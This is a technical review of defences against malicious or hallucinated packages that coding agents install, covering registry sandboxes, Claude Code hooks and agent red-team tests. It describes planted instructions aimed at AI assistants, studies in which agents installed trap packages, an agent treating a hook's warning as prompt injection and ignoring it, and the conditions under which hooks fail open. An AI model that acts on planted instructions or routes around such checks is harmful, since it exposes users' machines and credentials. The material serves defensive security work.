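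Mondoo gives the package the maximum severity score of 10, although its copy of the entry describes a reconnaissance probe. The scripts did not take passwords or keys. The publisher may have been preparing an attack, or looking for vulnerable companies in the hope of a reward for reporting the vulnerabilities. Either way, the package collected data without permission. But its name seems to have come from a real command rather than a model's invention, so it is not a clear case of slopsquatting.

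There seems to be no documented case of malware on PyPI under a name that a model had already invented. The closest are the ten PyPI names in Churilov's study that had once hosted malware, but the attackers may have chosen those names only because they misspell the names of popular packages.

This absence is only weak evidence that attackers have stayed away from PyPI. To document a case, an investigator would have to show that a model produced the name before the attacker registered it. People who report malware have little reason to check this, and the creation date they would need is lost when PyPI removes the package.

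### What a sandbox would have recorded

| What the registrant published | Where | Contents | What a sandbox could record during installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `huggingface-cli` | PyPI | Nothing | An ordinary install |
| `react-codeshift` | npm | Nothing | An ordinary install |
| HalluSquatting test resources | GitHub and ClawHub | Instructions for an AI assistant | Nothing, because no package is installed |
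| Hertz's test packages | Python and JavaScript registries | Code that reports an install | A connection to an outside server |
| The Clerk-related package | npm | Scripts that send details of the user and machine | A connection to an outside server, and the data sent |

A behavioural sandbox would have correctly passed both empty packages, since neither did anything for it to detect. These two cases therefore cannot show whether the same sandbox would have caught malware under the same names, and they cannot be used to estimate its miss rate. They show only that a safeguard is needed at install time.

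A sandbox could have recorded the reports that Hertz's packages sent. If the Python packages sent theirs during installation, they must have relied on a source distribution. But the connection alone would have done little to distinguish Hertz's harmless packages from the Clerk-related one, since each contacted an unfamiliar server and did nothing useful. A rule that flags every such connection would catch both, but with many false alarms.

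Of these packages, only the Clerk-related one has a known verdict from a sandbox project. Mondoo records that OpenSSF's Package Analysis, which runs newly published packages in a sandbox, identified it as malicious. This is encouraging, but the package's scripts contacted the server on every install, with no attempt at concealment.

A package sandbox would have done little against HalluSquatting, because the assistants copied a repository or a skill and never requested a package from PyPI. Even in a sandbox, the planted text would have had no effect there unless a model read it and acted on it.

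Hertz's four minutes also matter for where a sandbox should run. PyPI took hours to quarantine even the widely used litellm. A service that scans new uploads would have to identify and report a bad package within minutes to protect the first agent that asks for it. A sandbox on the developer's side can instead hold the install until its own test finishes, though the agent has to wait.

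## Checks that run before the agent installs anything

A sandbox needs some control over the agent's commands to hold an install until a test finishes. Some harnesses provide this control through hooks, which are user-supplied programs that run at fixed points in the harness's loop. The harness runs them even if the model ignores the instructions in its prompt. Two research teams have used hooks for quicker checks that look up a package's name, source or version without running its code.

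### How a hook blocks an install

Claude Code runs its PreToolUse hooks after the model has written a command and before anything executes. According to Anthropic, the hook receives the full command as structured text, or the details of the change if the request is a file edit. It can allow the request, deny it, prompt the user to decide, or defer it. If several hooks return different decisions, a denial overrides the rest.

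When the model asks to run `pip install` with an unfamiliar name, a hook can look up the package and deny the request if, for example, the package is only four hours old. Pip never starts, and the model receives the reason for the denial instead of pip's output, so it can choose another package or tell the user. If the hook finds nothing wrong, it can return no decision, and the command then goes through the usual approval process. In a similar example from Anthropic's guide to hooks, a hook stops the model from editing npm's record of exact package versions.

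Claude Code calls hooks whether or not a request needs permission, so they still run when a user has turned off approval prompts. In auto mode, where a classifier decides on many requests, a hook can normally still send a request to the user. Companies can also install hooks that employees' settings can't disable.

A hook could therefore send the package to the sandbox, wait for the result, and deny the install if the result was bad. But by default, Claude Code lets a command continue to the usual approval step when its hook fails. This happens if the hook crashes, if its file path contains a typo, if a remote sandbox returns a server error, or if the hook exceeds its time limit, which is 600 seconds for most hooks. Exit code 1, the usual sign of failure on Unix systems, doesn't block the install either. To block it, the hook has to exit with code 2 or return an explicit denial.

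Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code users can set `onFailure` to `"block"` so that a failed or late hook stops the command. Without that setting, a package that makes the sandbox hang is still installed. A slow sandbox could also use the defer option, which suspends the session, with no timeout, until another program resumes it. This option works only in non-interactive sessions, and only when the model makes a single request in that turn.

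A hook also runs only for the types of request it is set up to match. On Windows, Claude Code can run commands through PowerShell, and a hook that matches only Bash commands doesn't run for those. A hook that matches only file-edit requests doesn't run when a shell command rewrites a file.

### The same model in different harnesses

None of the four harnesses that Bagmar and Saraf examined came with a package check, so in June 2026 they tested how well the agents avoided unsafe installs on their own. They built twelve scenarios, each a working Python project with a trap in its instructions or files. The traps were wrong package names, untrusted package servers, versions with known vulnerabilities, altered pip settings, and an error message that recommended a package. The agents received a request to set up the project, with no mention of security.

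Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of harness and model, with 10 or 30 runs of each scenario. They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing. The table gives totals across the nine combinations for seven of the traps.

| What was wrong | Runs that caught it |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling | 268 of 270 (99%) |
| Plausible variant of a real name, such as one without its hyphen | 217 of 270 (80%) |
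| Package recommended by an error message | 90 of 90 (100%) |
| Untrusted server on the internet | 30 of 90 (33%) |
| Extra server listed inside a requirements file | 25 of 90 (28%) |
| Untrusted server on the same machine | 17 of 90 (19%) |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 (0%) |

Bagmar and Saraf suggest that models recognise misspelled names because security advisories often mention them, while adding a package server is routine in company projects. The totals combine agents that behaved very differently. Cursor installed the plausible variant in 28 of 30 runs, but Claude Opus 4.8 never did in either of its harnesses.

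Bagmar and Saraf gave the same model the same project in two harnesses to separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. Opus 4.8 caught the untrusted local server in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. When the server was on the internet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it in none of 10 runs in Claude Code but in all 10 in Copilot CLI. Neither harness was safer overall, so a test of a model in one harness is weak evidence of its safety in another.

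It is less clear which part of the harness made the difference. Bagmar and Saraf attribute Claude Code's result to its pause before each command, and Copilot CLI's to a system prompt that mentions security. But they ran every harness non-interactively, so nobody was there to use the pause. The transcripts show that when Opus caught the local server, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it, and found code that searched the environment for keys and passwords. In a run where Sonnet missed the attack, it followed the instructions without opening the package.

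In 68 of the 91 runs where an agent tried to install a wrong package name, it noticed the mistake afterwards. If the package had been a malicious source distribution, the attacker's code would already have run.

### Security prompts and a fixed check

Telling the agent to be careful helped, but only with the danger the prompt described. Bagmar and Saraf tested three OpenAI models in Codex CLI on the requirements file with an extra package server, running each prompt 15 times. Without a security prompt, the models caught nothing. A general request to be careful raised the detection rate to 33%, an instruction to verify names and sources raised it to 87%, and a detailed rule about package servers raised it to 93%.

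None of these prompts led the models to refuse a vulnerable version. When Bagmar and Saraf told Sonnet 4.6 to check versions against known vulnerabilities, it caught the problem in all 10 runs, up from 2 of 10. The models evidently knew about the vulnerabilities but didn't apply that knowledge during an ordinary setup.

Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a hook for Claude Code, about 400 lines of Python, that checks each `pip install` command before it runs. The hook blocks the command in any of these cases:

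- The name closely resembles that of a popular package.
- PyPI has no package with that name.
- The package first appeared less than 30 days ago.
- The command uses a server that isn't on a list of trusted ones.
- A requirements file adds such a server.
- The command changes which configuration file pip reads.
- The requested version has a known vulnerability that a later release fixes.

The hook caught 10 of the 11 scenarios it was meant to cover. It missed the one with a package recommended in an error message, because that was a real PyPI package with an unrelated purpose. Every model had refused to install that package in every run, since nothing else in the project mentioned it. The hook did catch the vulnerable versions that every model had installed.

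Bagmar and Saraf tested the hook on the attacks they had built it to stop, so this result shows that it works as designed, but not how it would perform against an attacker who knew about it. The hook also reads only `pip install` commands, including those run through the installer uv, and other commands can install a project's dependencies without naming them.

The false alarm rate is also uncertain. The name and source checks flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI, or 0.5%. Those packages are long established, so the figure leaves out false alarms from the age check, which blocks every project for its first 30 days.

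The age check matters most for slopsquatting, in which an attacker uploads a malicious package to PyPI under a name that models invent. Such a package passes the checks that it exists, comes from a trusted server and has no listed vulnerability. Unless its name resembles a popular one, only its age can trigger the hook, and only for a month. The study did not test this case. In a control project whose documentation named no packages, all seven models inferred the correct name from the code in every run, so none used an invented one.

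### YUL: checking dependency files

Agents often add a package by writing it into the project's manifest, a file such as `requirements.txt` that lists the packages a project needs, instead of naming it in an install command. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) presents a hook that checks these files, mainly to stop agents from choosing outdated versions from their training data.

When an agent tries to save a manifest, YUL reads the new content before it reaches the disk. It looks up the latest stable release of each listed package in the registry, and blocks the change if an entry names an older release, sets a version range that excludes the latest one, or names a package that doesn't exist. It then sends the agent a message with the correct version. For example, if an entry names numpy 1.26.4 when the latest release is 2.5.4, YUL rejects it and tells the agent to use 2.5.4. The agent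 tries again, and YUL repeats the check until every entry passes.

YUL also checks install commands, but only those that specify a version. A command without one fetches the latest release, so YUL lets it pass. This is reasonable for a tool aimed at outdated versions, but it means YUL doesn't look up the package name in a plain `pip install` command, the kind used in the usual example of slopsquatting.

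Sharma and colleagues tested YUL on 60 tasks, ten for each of six software ecosystems, including PyPI. Each task was a feature request that didn't mention any package. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each attempted every task three times with YUL and three times without it, for a total of 720 runs.

| | Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated version chosen without YUL | 42 of 146 valid runs (29%) | 54 of 139 valid runs (39%) |
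| Outdated choices corrected with YUL | 39 of 42 (93%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |
| Outdated Python packages without YUL | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |

A run is valid if the agent used the package the task was about. Most of the outdated choices came from GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code, where both agents chose an old version every time. Without those runs, the rates fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent chose an outdated Python package, with or without YUL, because they usually added packages with a command that looks up the latest release. The correction rates therefore include no Python cases.

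Sharma and colleagues report no invented package names in any of the 720 runs. Their only evidence on hallucinated packages is a staged test in which they told Claude Code to add a nonexistent Java package without looking it up. Claude Code tried, and YUL blocked the change. The evaluation gives good evidence that agents will correct a version when a hook specifies which one to use, but very little evidence about slopsquatting.

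An invented name is also harder to correct, since YUL has no version to suggest and can only tell the agent to use a real package. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu tried to avoid such names by rerunning the model with more randomness. Their small model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced flagged packages for 114 of 300 requests, many of which they had written to provoke mistakes. A retry fixed 28 of the 114. A larger Llama model then fixed 14 of the 85 remaining cases it was given.

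YUL's few failures show how an agent might disregard a sandbox's verdict. In 11 runs, DeepSeek flagged YUL's message as a possible prompt injection, meaning an attacker's instructions hidden in the text a model reads, and in two of those it kept the outdated version as a result. OpenCode had presented the message as an ordinary error from the file-writing tool. Claude Code labels such messages as coming from a hook and instructs the model to treat them as if the user had written them, and Opus never flagged the message as a possible injection.

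### Why an existence check passes a registered name

An existence check looks up a package name on PyPI. It blocks the install if PyPI returns status code 404, which means that no such package exists, and allows it if PyPI returns 200, which means that one does. Once an attacker registers a name that an agent invented, PyPI returns 200 and the check allows the install. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) calls a registry lookup "structurally blind" to such a package.

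For a direct `pip install`, checking that the package name exists stops only installs that would have failed anyway. The check is more useful for manifests. If an invented name stays in a requirements file, somebody may register it before the next person installs the project, so it helps to reject the name when the agent writes it.

Existence checks also raise false alarms when they read names from import statements. Hillah and colleagues had six models write 1,134 programs for a standard set of coding tasks. The only imported names missing from PyPI were `dateutil` and `cv2`, which belong to the real packages `python-dateutil` and `opencv-python`. A table matching import names to packages fixes this, but the checker has to look up the original name on PyPI first. Otherwise it would treat `cv2` as `opencv-python` and never examine a package that somebody had uploaded as `cv2`. Raj and Sahu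 therefore consult their table only when PyPI has no package under the original name.

Schipper found both kinds of error in one developer's records. Schipper's agents proposed 34 different packages in August 2026, and the only one missing from the registries was Schipper's own unpublished tool, which was installed locally. A faulty script also mistook three ordinary English words for package names, and packages with all three names existed.

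Models are unreliable at checking whether a name is real. In *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), seven models judged whether given add-on skills for agents existed, and on average they did no better than guessing. They were worse at judging names they had invented than names from other models. The invented skill names differed from the closest real ones by an average of 6.85 characters, too many for a misspelling filter to catch. Invented package names may be easier to filter, since many of those that Churilov found in 2026 were one character away from a real package.

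Some detectors look at a package's registry entry as well as its name. Raj and Sahu trained a classifier that mostly relies on how many maintainers a package has and whether it links to a GitHub repository. It raised 90 alarms about packages that did exist. Some were for lookalikes such as `pil`, which people confuse with `pillow`, but others were for a Mozilla package. Nobody checked whether any of the flagged packages were malicious. Publishers write much of the registry information themselves, so a complete entry is weak evidence that a package is safe.

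Hillah and colleagues use similar clues but report a probability instead of a verdict. They give a package that is less than 180 days old and names no author a 30% chance of being a hallucination or an attack, a figure based on their judgement rather than data. This rule flagged two young PyPI packages that had passed a plain lookup. Their prompts had asked for both packages by name, so the models hadn't invented them, and Hillah and colleagues do not claim that either is malicious. A 30% score may justify a closer look, for example in a sandbox, but not an automatic block.

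### Malware lists and release delays

Other tools check packages against a malware database instead of judging them by name or registry entry. Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain, as Sharma and colleagues describe them, wrap the package manager and block any package listed in such a database. These tools should raise few false alarms, because somebody has already identified each listed package as malicious, but they can't stop an attack that nobody has reported yet.

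A tool can also miss a listed malicious package if it filters out the relevant entries. Bagmar and Saraf's hook queries OSV, which records malicious packages as well as vulnerabilities, but only when a request specifies a version. The hook ignores entries with no fixed release, so it would ignore an entry for a package whose every version is malicious.

A release delay, or cooldown, refuses any package version published within the last few days, which gives people time to find malware. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) lists several JavaScript package managers that offer this option, as well as uv, which many Python developers use instead of pip. The update tool Renovate introduced a delay in 2019 for a different reason. npm let publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break projects that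 had already adopted it.

Tanaka and colleagues studied Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, which has offered a delay since July 2025. By the end of April 2026, 135 of the 1,462 popular projects they examined had tried it. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where they could find one. Most projects that set a general delay chose seven days. One project misspelled the setting's name, so it had no delay even though its configuration file appeared to contain one.

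Dependabot's delay doesn't protect an agent that runs its own install command, because Dependabot only proposes updates to packages a project already uses. A delay in the package manager would apply to that command. The table compares such a delay with the other checks in three cases of malware on PyPI.

| Check | Invented name, registered yesterday | Same package two months later | Malicious release of a popular package, one hour old |
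|---|---|---|---|
| Existence check | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Malware list | Blocks if listed | Blocks if listed | Blocks if listed |
| Seven-day delay | Blocks | Passes | Blocks |
| YUL's latest-release rule | Passes | Passes | Passes, and blocks the older, safe release |

### Waiting or taking the latest release

YUL's rule conflicts with delaying new releases, as the last row of the table suggests. The malicious litellm releases of March 2026 were available for about two and a half hours. If an agent had written the previous, safe version into a manifest during that time, YUL's rule would have rejected it and recommended the malicious one. With a seven-day delay, the agent would have kept the safe version, and PyPI would have quarantined the project long before the delay ended.

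Sharma and colleagues prefer the latest release because old versions contain vulnerabilities that attackers already know about. They cite a 2015 study in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. That is a correlation, and teams that neglect updates may also neglect other security work. But waiting to install new releases does delay urgent fixes as well as malware.

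The two aims conflict less if a check requires a version without known vulnerabilities instead of the newest one. Bagmar and Saraf's hook, for example, accepts an older version unless it has a known flaw that a later release fixes. If the fix is only a day old, somebody still has to decide which risk is greater. Dependabot allows different delays for major, minor and patch releases, which could let small fixes through sooner, but each of these settings appeared in fewer than 10% of the configurations that Tanaka and colleagues examined.

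A delay has a different weakness against a package under an invented name, because the attacker doesn't need the package to be new and can upload it and wait for the delay to pass. The delay helps only if someone discovers the malware during that time. Some packages in Guo and colleagues' data went undiscovered for over two months. A seven-day delay would have given no protection against them after the first week, and a malware list would not have included them until someone discovered them.

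## Sandboxes that run new packages at registry scale: Package Analysis and OSCAR

Some projects try to find malware before any user reports it, by installing packages in a sandbox soon after publication.

### Installing all of PyPI

One researcher tried this on the whole of PyPI when it held about 268,000 packages, less than a third of today's total. Rented cloud servers ran `pip install` on the latest release of each package inside a Docker container, while a monitoring tool called sysdig recorded system calls. A system call is a request to the operating system's kernel, which a program must make to open a file, contact a server or start another program. Sysdig can record these requests even when a package's source code is disguised.

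The recordings covered about 245,000 packages and took up roughly a terabyte. During installation, 60,725 packages (25%) ran commands, but only 460 (0.2%) contacted a server other than PyPI's. Most of this activity looked legitimate. For example, packages often run commands to compile code, and many of the 460 made the same connection because they shared a dependency. One person could look through the outside connections, but there were too many commands to review that way.

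The most harmful package that the researcher described searched a project's Git configuration for an access token and sent it to an outside server. It had more than 400 downloads in 30 days, even though its name included the word "malicious". The researcher found no significantly harmful package without that word in its name. This is weak evidence about how much malware reaches PyPI, because the researcher tested only packages that PyPI had not yet removed, and installed them without importing them.

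### How Package Analysis handles a new upload

Package Analysis, an OpenSSF project, runs continuously, so it can test a package before PyPI removes it. OpenSSF describes a pipeline with these steps:

1. A companion project called Package Feeds watches PyPI, npm and other registries for new uploads.
2. A scheduler creates a job for each upload and places it in a queue.
3. A worker takes the job and runs the package in a container isolated by gVisor. This Google software handles the container's system calls itself, so the package has little direct contact with the host's kernel.
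4. During the run, the tool strace records system calls, and a packet capture records network traffic.
5. A loader copies the results into a public database on BigQuery, Google's data service.

*Pack-A-Mal* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends this software and describes what happens inside the sandbox. The package goes through install, import and execute phases, so the recording also covers code that a plain `pip install` would never run. The default execution time is 10 seconds. The software then extracts the commands, files, host names and IP addresses from the strace log. The original version left the system calls themselves out of the report, so Vu and colleagues added them.

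According to its documentation on pkg.go.dev, a reference site for Go software, Package Analysis logs an error and treats the results as invalid if the sandbox fails, but treats them as valid if the package crashes. The results include the last phase that ran and how it ended. Anyone who relies on a clean result should check that phase, because a package that crashed during installation was never imported and so shows no suspicious activity at import.

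*Introducing OpenSSF's Malicious Packages Repository* (Brown and Harush Kadouri, 2023) explains that the project uses a set of rules to decide whether the recorded behaviour is malicious. If it is, the project publishes a report in a public collection called Malicious Packages, which also accepts reports from companies and individual researchers.

### Launch findings and present state

*Introducing Package Analysis* (Brown and Wheeler, 2022) reported that the prototype had identified more than 200 malicious packages on PyPI and npm in one month. The vast majority were typosquatting or dependency confusion attacks. They usually contained a simple script that ran during installation and sent an outside server a few details about the machine, such as its name or the user's name. Brown and Wheeler thought most came from security researchers hoping for a reward, since the scripts took little of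 value and were not disguised.

Google (2022) found these packages with simple database queries. Many contacted the same few services for receiving callbacks, despite having no apparent connection to each other or to those services. Many also had version numbers such as 99.10.9 with no earlier release, which fits dependency confusion, where the installer picks the highest version. A more dangerous PyPI package downloaded a backdoor from GitHub, installed it in the Windows version of the chat program Discord, and stole the user's login token. Google spotted it from its requests to GitHub, Discord and a service that looks up IP addresses.

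These results show that a sandbox can find unconcealed malware across whole registries. They don't include a miss rate because nobody knew how many malicious packages had gone undetected. However, *PyFEX* (2026) later tested Package Analysis on known malware.

The project still appears to be running. OpenSSF's *Package Analysis* page describes it in the present tense, and on May 25, 2026, OpenSSF Scorecard (2026), an automated check of code repositories, counted 30 commits in the previous 90 days. The same check found no activity on reported issues, no published releases, and 19 known vulnerabilities. The commits show that somebody maintains the code, but not that the sandbox is testing new uploads. Mondoo lists the Clerk-related npm package from July 2026 as a Package Analysis detection, which is better evidence that testing continues. That package behaved much like the typical finding of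 2022.

The Malicious Packages collection held over 15,000 reports when it launched in 2023. OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 66,000 reports for npm and 10,000 for PyPI, and records that the collection became a separate project in 2025. Many contributors submit reports, so these totals don't show how many malicious packages Package Analysis has found.

### OSCAR: calling a package's functions

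*Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents OSCAR, a sandbox for PyPI and npm packages. The team came from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the financial technology company Ant Group. OSCAR tests each package in its own Docker container, in three steps.

It first installs the package from a copy already inside the container, which keeps most download traffic out of the recording. Then it imports every module it finds in the installed package. Finally, it calls the functions and classes in those modules to trigger code that would otherwise run only when a program used it.

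A function often fails immediately if it receives the wrong kind of input. MalOSS, the system behind *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020), passed empty values to functions. OSCAR instead reads the source code to work out each parameter's name, type and default value, then generates matching inputs. For example, if a function expects a web address and a number of retries, OSCAR can pass it text and an integer. This is a form of fuzz testing, which runs a program with many generated inputs to see what it does.

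OSCAR records network, file and process activity at two levels. Inside Python, it intercepts calls to selected library functions, such as those that open a file, send a web request or start a program, and logs their arguments, which show what data the package was sending and to whom. Attackers can avoid those functions by writing their own, so OSCAR also uses Falco, which monitors activity at the operating system level.

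The logs are checked against two lists of rules. The white list removes harmless background activity, such as requests to local servers and changes to temporary folders. The black list covers unknown IP addresses, malicious domains, sensitive data such as passwords, sensitive files such as `/etc/passwd`, and programs that attackers often use, such as the network tool `nc`. A package that matches the black list generally counts as malicious, but a person has to review any package that sends personal or sensitive information to an unknown domain.

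That exception would be a problem for a coding agent. Many malicious packages do this, so the agent might have to wait for a reviewer when an answer matters most.

### OSCAR's results on PyPI

Zheng and colleagues compared OSCAR with static tools on 500 malicious PyPI packages, drawn at random from a public collection, and 1,500 popular harmless ones. They also collected harmless packages that a static tool could mistake for malicious ones. Of these, 181 contained obfuscated (deliberately hard-to-read) code, and 223 contained code that downloads files and starts programs.

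| Tool | Malicious packages missed | False alarms, popular packages | False alarms, obfuscated code | False alarms, download and execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 77 of 500 (15.4%) | 4 of 1,500 (0.3%) | 1.10% | 1.35% |
| GuardDog | 28 of 500 (5.6%) | 61 of 1,500 (4.1%) | 12.71% | 24.22% |
| SAP | 69 of 500 (13.8%) | 163 of 1,500 (10.9%) | 36.46% | 21.08% |
| OSSGadget | 381 of 500 (76.2%) | 98 of 1,500 (6.5%) | 34.81% | 22.42% |
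| Bandit4Mal | 391 of 500 (78.2%) | 208 of 1,500 (13.9%) | 34.25% | 58.30% |
| AppInspector | 408 of 500 (81.6%) | 664 of 1,500 (44.3%) | 82.87% | 83.86% |

OSCAR had by far the lowest false alarm rates, but GuardDog missed about a third as many malicious packages as OSCAR did. GuardDog matches source code and package details against rules, and more than 70% of its correct detections came from a single rule that flags any package whose `setup.py` replaces the standard install routine. That rule works well as long as attackers keep using this method, but it doesn't identify what the package does.

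The difference in false alarms matters more at registry scale. In the earlier example of 750 new projects, 10 of them malicious, OSCAR would catch 8 or 9 and raise about 2 false alarms, while GuardDog would catch 9 and raise about 30. But new projects may be harder to judge than popular ones. If OSCAR's false alarm rate were 1.35%, its rate on packages that download and execute files, it would raise about 10 false alarms, and roughly half its alerts would be wrong.

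The harmless package `ctcdecode` shows why running the code helps. Its `setup.py` downloads files and runs commands to prepare the installation. GuardDog, Bandit4Mal and AppInspector all flagged the package because it contained that code, while OSCAR could check which server the package contacted and what it sent.

A tool's threshold also affects these rates. Bandit4Mal flagged 86% of harmless packages in Guo and colleagues' study. Zheng and colleagues counted only its high-severity, high-confidence alarms. On their packages, it flagged 14% of the harmless ones but missed 78% of the malware.

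OSCAR did better on npm, where it missed 41 of 500 malicious packages (8.2%) and flagged 3 of 1,500 popular ones (0.2%). GuardDog missed 162 of the same 500. OSCAR wrongly flagged 3.20% of harmless npm packages with obfuscated code and 1.94% of those with download-and-execute behavior. Combining the npm and PyPI results would therefore make OSCAR look better at detecting Python malware than it is.

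Zheng and colleagues give several reasons for the misses. OSCAR's sandbox runs Linux, so malware that targets Windows does nothing there. Some packages detect the sandbox, and some functions need inputs too complex for OSCAR to generate. Some older PyPI packages also failed to install because of version mismatches. Zheng and colleagues believe that malware that runs only under such strict conditions is rare, since it would also fail on many victims' machines, but they give no count.

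The comparison doesn't rank OSCAR against Package Analysis or any other sandbox, because all the other tools were static. Another limitation is that some of the malicious test packages may have resembled ones Zheng and colleagues had already seen, since they had been refining OSCAR's rules on live registry data since January 2023.

They also don't report how many packages OSCAR caught only by calling functions. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) suggests the number may be small. Of the 219 malicious packages its detector found on PyPI, 94.4% acted at install time and 4.2% at import time, which leaves about three that acted only when a function was called. But a detector may be more likely to miss such packages, so the true share could be higher.

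### Eighteen months at Ant Group

Ant Group keeps its own copies, or mirrors, of PyPI and npm. From January 2023 to June 2024, OSCAR monitored package updates on both mirrors and identified 1,235 malicious PyPI packages and 10,404 malicious npm packages. Ant Group then removed them from its mirrors.

Of the PyPI packages, 1,092 (88%) leaked information and 132 executed commands. The remaining 11 included one cryptocurrency miner and one researcher's proof of concept. March 2024 had the most malicious PyPI packages, with 314. Attackers uploaded over a hundred packages that month to steal browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallet credentials and Discord tokens, and gave some of them names that were misspellings of `requests`.

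The deployment is good evidence that this kind of sandbox can run for a long time and find real malware. But Zheng and colleagues don't say how many packages OSCAR tested in total or how many alarms were false, so the deployment provides no miss rate or false alarm rate. They write that running packages leads to "a high number of false positives", which seems at odds with 4 false alarms in 1,500. They may have meant the live system, where reviewers had to examine many of the alerts.

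The mirrors also lagged behind the official registries. If PyPI removed a malicious package quickly, the package might never reach the mirror, and OSCAR would never test it. Ant Group developers who installed only from the mirror were safe from such a package, but an agent that installs directly from PyPI could download it before it is removed.

Testing a PyPI package took an average of 165 seconds without parallel processing. At that speed, one sandbox would need about 34 hours to test a day's 750 new projects. Existing projects also publish new versions, and PyPI (2025) counted more than 3.9 million new files in 2025, or about 10,700 a day. Testing each file separately would keep about 20 sandboxes running continuously, which a company the size of Ant Group can easily afford.

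### Telling malware from an ordinary install

A sandbox records a lot of activity even when nothing is wrong. SafeDep, a company that scans packages for malware, has described this problem in its own operations. Its first article, *Dynamic Malware Analysis of Open Source Packages at Scale*, explains that the company borrowed ideas from OpenSSF's Package Analysis but built its own system because it considered Package Analysis too closely tied to Google's infrastructure. It also wanted to monitor packages without strace and support different kinds of sandbox.

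| System | Installs the package | Imports it | Runs more of its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experiment on all of PyPI | Yes | No | No |
| Package Analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the execute phase |
| OSCAR | Yes | Yes, every module | Yes, with generated inputs |
| SafeDep, as first described | Yes | No, but planned | No, but planned |

SafeDep's system stored more than 100,000 events within an hour and about 12.5 million in its first two weeks. Three kinds of harmless activity made the events hard to interpret. Many packages run build tools such as `make` during installation. Package managers also produce their own activity, which varies by version. Some build tools send usage statistics to their developers, and without inspecting the messages' contents, SafeDep couldn't tell this traffic from malware contacting its operator.

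By the time of its second article, *Catching the Silent Threat*, SafeDep had collected nearly 28 million events from more than 380,000 packages, too many for anyone to read. SafeDep therefore built a baseline of normal install behavior by counting how often each IP address and program appeared. Most installs contact the same registries and run the same build tools, so analysts could concentrate on the rare addresses and programs.

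One such address led to an npm package that imitated a popular tool for checking code style. SafeDep's static analysis had missed it, and a manual review of its code was inconclusive. The package's install script only copied a settings file and installed further packages. One of those packages read the attacker's address from the settings, contacted the server, and ran whatever code came back. Neither package looked clearly malicious on its own, but the sandbox recorded the connection to the server.

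A baseline can direct attention to the right package, as it did here, but SafeDep calls the system early research and gives no error rates. People still had to look up the address, trace the dependencies and read the code. A harmless new package may also contact a rare address, for example to download a file from its author's own server. Malware can use common addresses, as the Discord malware of 2022 did when it fetched its backdoor from GitHub, which many legitimate packages use.

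The choice of baseline affects what a sandbox can find. The rules in *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* treat official registries and code-hosting services as expected destinations and flag other addresses. Those rules and OSCAR's white list are written by hand, while SafeDep's baseline comes from observed frequencies. Another option is to train a classifier on recorded installs, such as those in the dataset *QUT-DV25* (2025).

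Without a good baseline, the ordinary steps of an install can hide the malicious ones. *Operational Runtime Behavior Mining for Open-Source Supply Chain Security* (2026) reanalysed recorded package runs, including one of a malicious PyPI package with a disguised install-time payload. The most prominent activity it extracted from that run was the package manager's install command, with no direct sign of the payload.

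### Looking up earlier verdicts

An agent can benefit from these systems without its own sandbox, because a hook can look up earlier verdicts before it allows an install. *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) shows how to do this for the Malicious Packages collection. A program sends a package's name and registry to OSV's public service and checks whether any returned record has an identifier starting with "MAL-". It can also look up many packages at once.

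Such a query takes almost no time or compute and never runs the package. It can also stop malware that would show no malicious behavior in a new sandbox test, provided that someone has already identified it by other means. If the agent hallucinates a package name that attackers registered months ago, a lookup may be enough.

The reports contain errors. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*, which describes importing the collection into GitHub's own database, mentions records that name no usable version and a folder of withdrawn reports. GitHub publishes the imported malware warnings without human review because a delay would leave users exposed. To limit the damage from bad data, it stops any import that contains unusually many reports, and it can reverse a whole batch at once. The resulting Dependabot alerts concern packages a project already depends on, so they may come too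 late for an agent that has just installed a malicious package.

A missing report is harder to interpret than a wrong one because the collection lists only malicious packages. A query returns the same empty result for a package that passed every test, one that crashed in the sandbox, and one that nobody has tested yet. Package Analysis's public database holds records of the runs, which can help distinguish these cases, but a hook that queries only OSV doesn't retrieve those records.

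A package registered minutes ago is the most likely to be untested, because the monitoring system has to detect the upload, run the package and apply its rules before it can publish a verdict in the feed. There seem to be no published figures for how long Package Analysis takes to do all this. The available timings cover only parts of the process or other ways of finding malware.

| What was timed | Time |
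|---|---|
| OSCAR's test of one PyPI package | 165 seconds on average |
| First install of one of Hertz's test packages | Within 4 minutes |
| litellm, from upload to first report | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| litellm, from upload to quarantine | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| telnyx, from upload to first report | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| telnyx, from upload to quarantine | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| PyPI's handling of malware reports in 2025 | 66% within 4 hours, 92% within 24 hours |

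The litellm and telnyx timings come from PyPI's report on the two popular packages, which attackers compromised in the same campaign. Reports from trusted researchers triggered the telnyx quarantine automatically, but it took longer than the litellm quarantine. In both cases, about half of the delay passed before anybody reported the malware. PyPI's figures for 2025 leave out this part because they measure how quickly PyPI handled reports.

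Thirteen users reported the litellm malware to PyPI, but a newly registered name may have no users yet, so an automatic sandbox is more valuable for new names. But a test as long as OSCAR's would take up most of Hertz's four minutes, even without queueing or human review.

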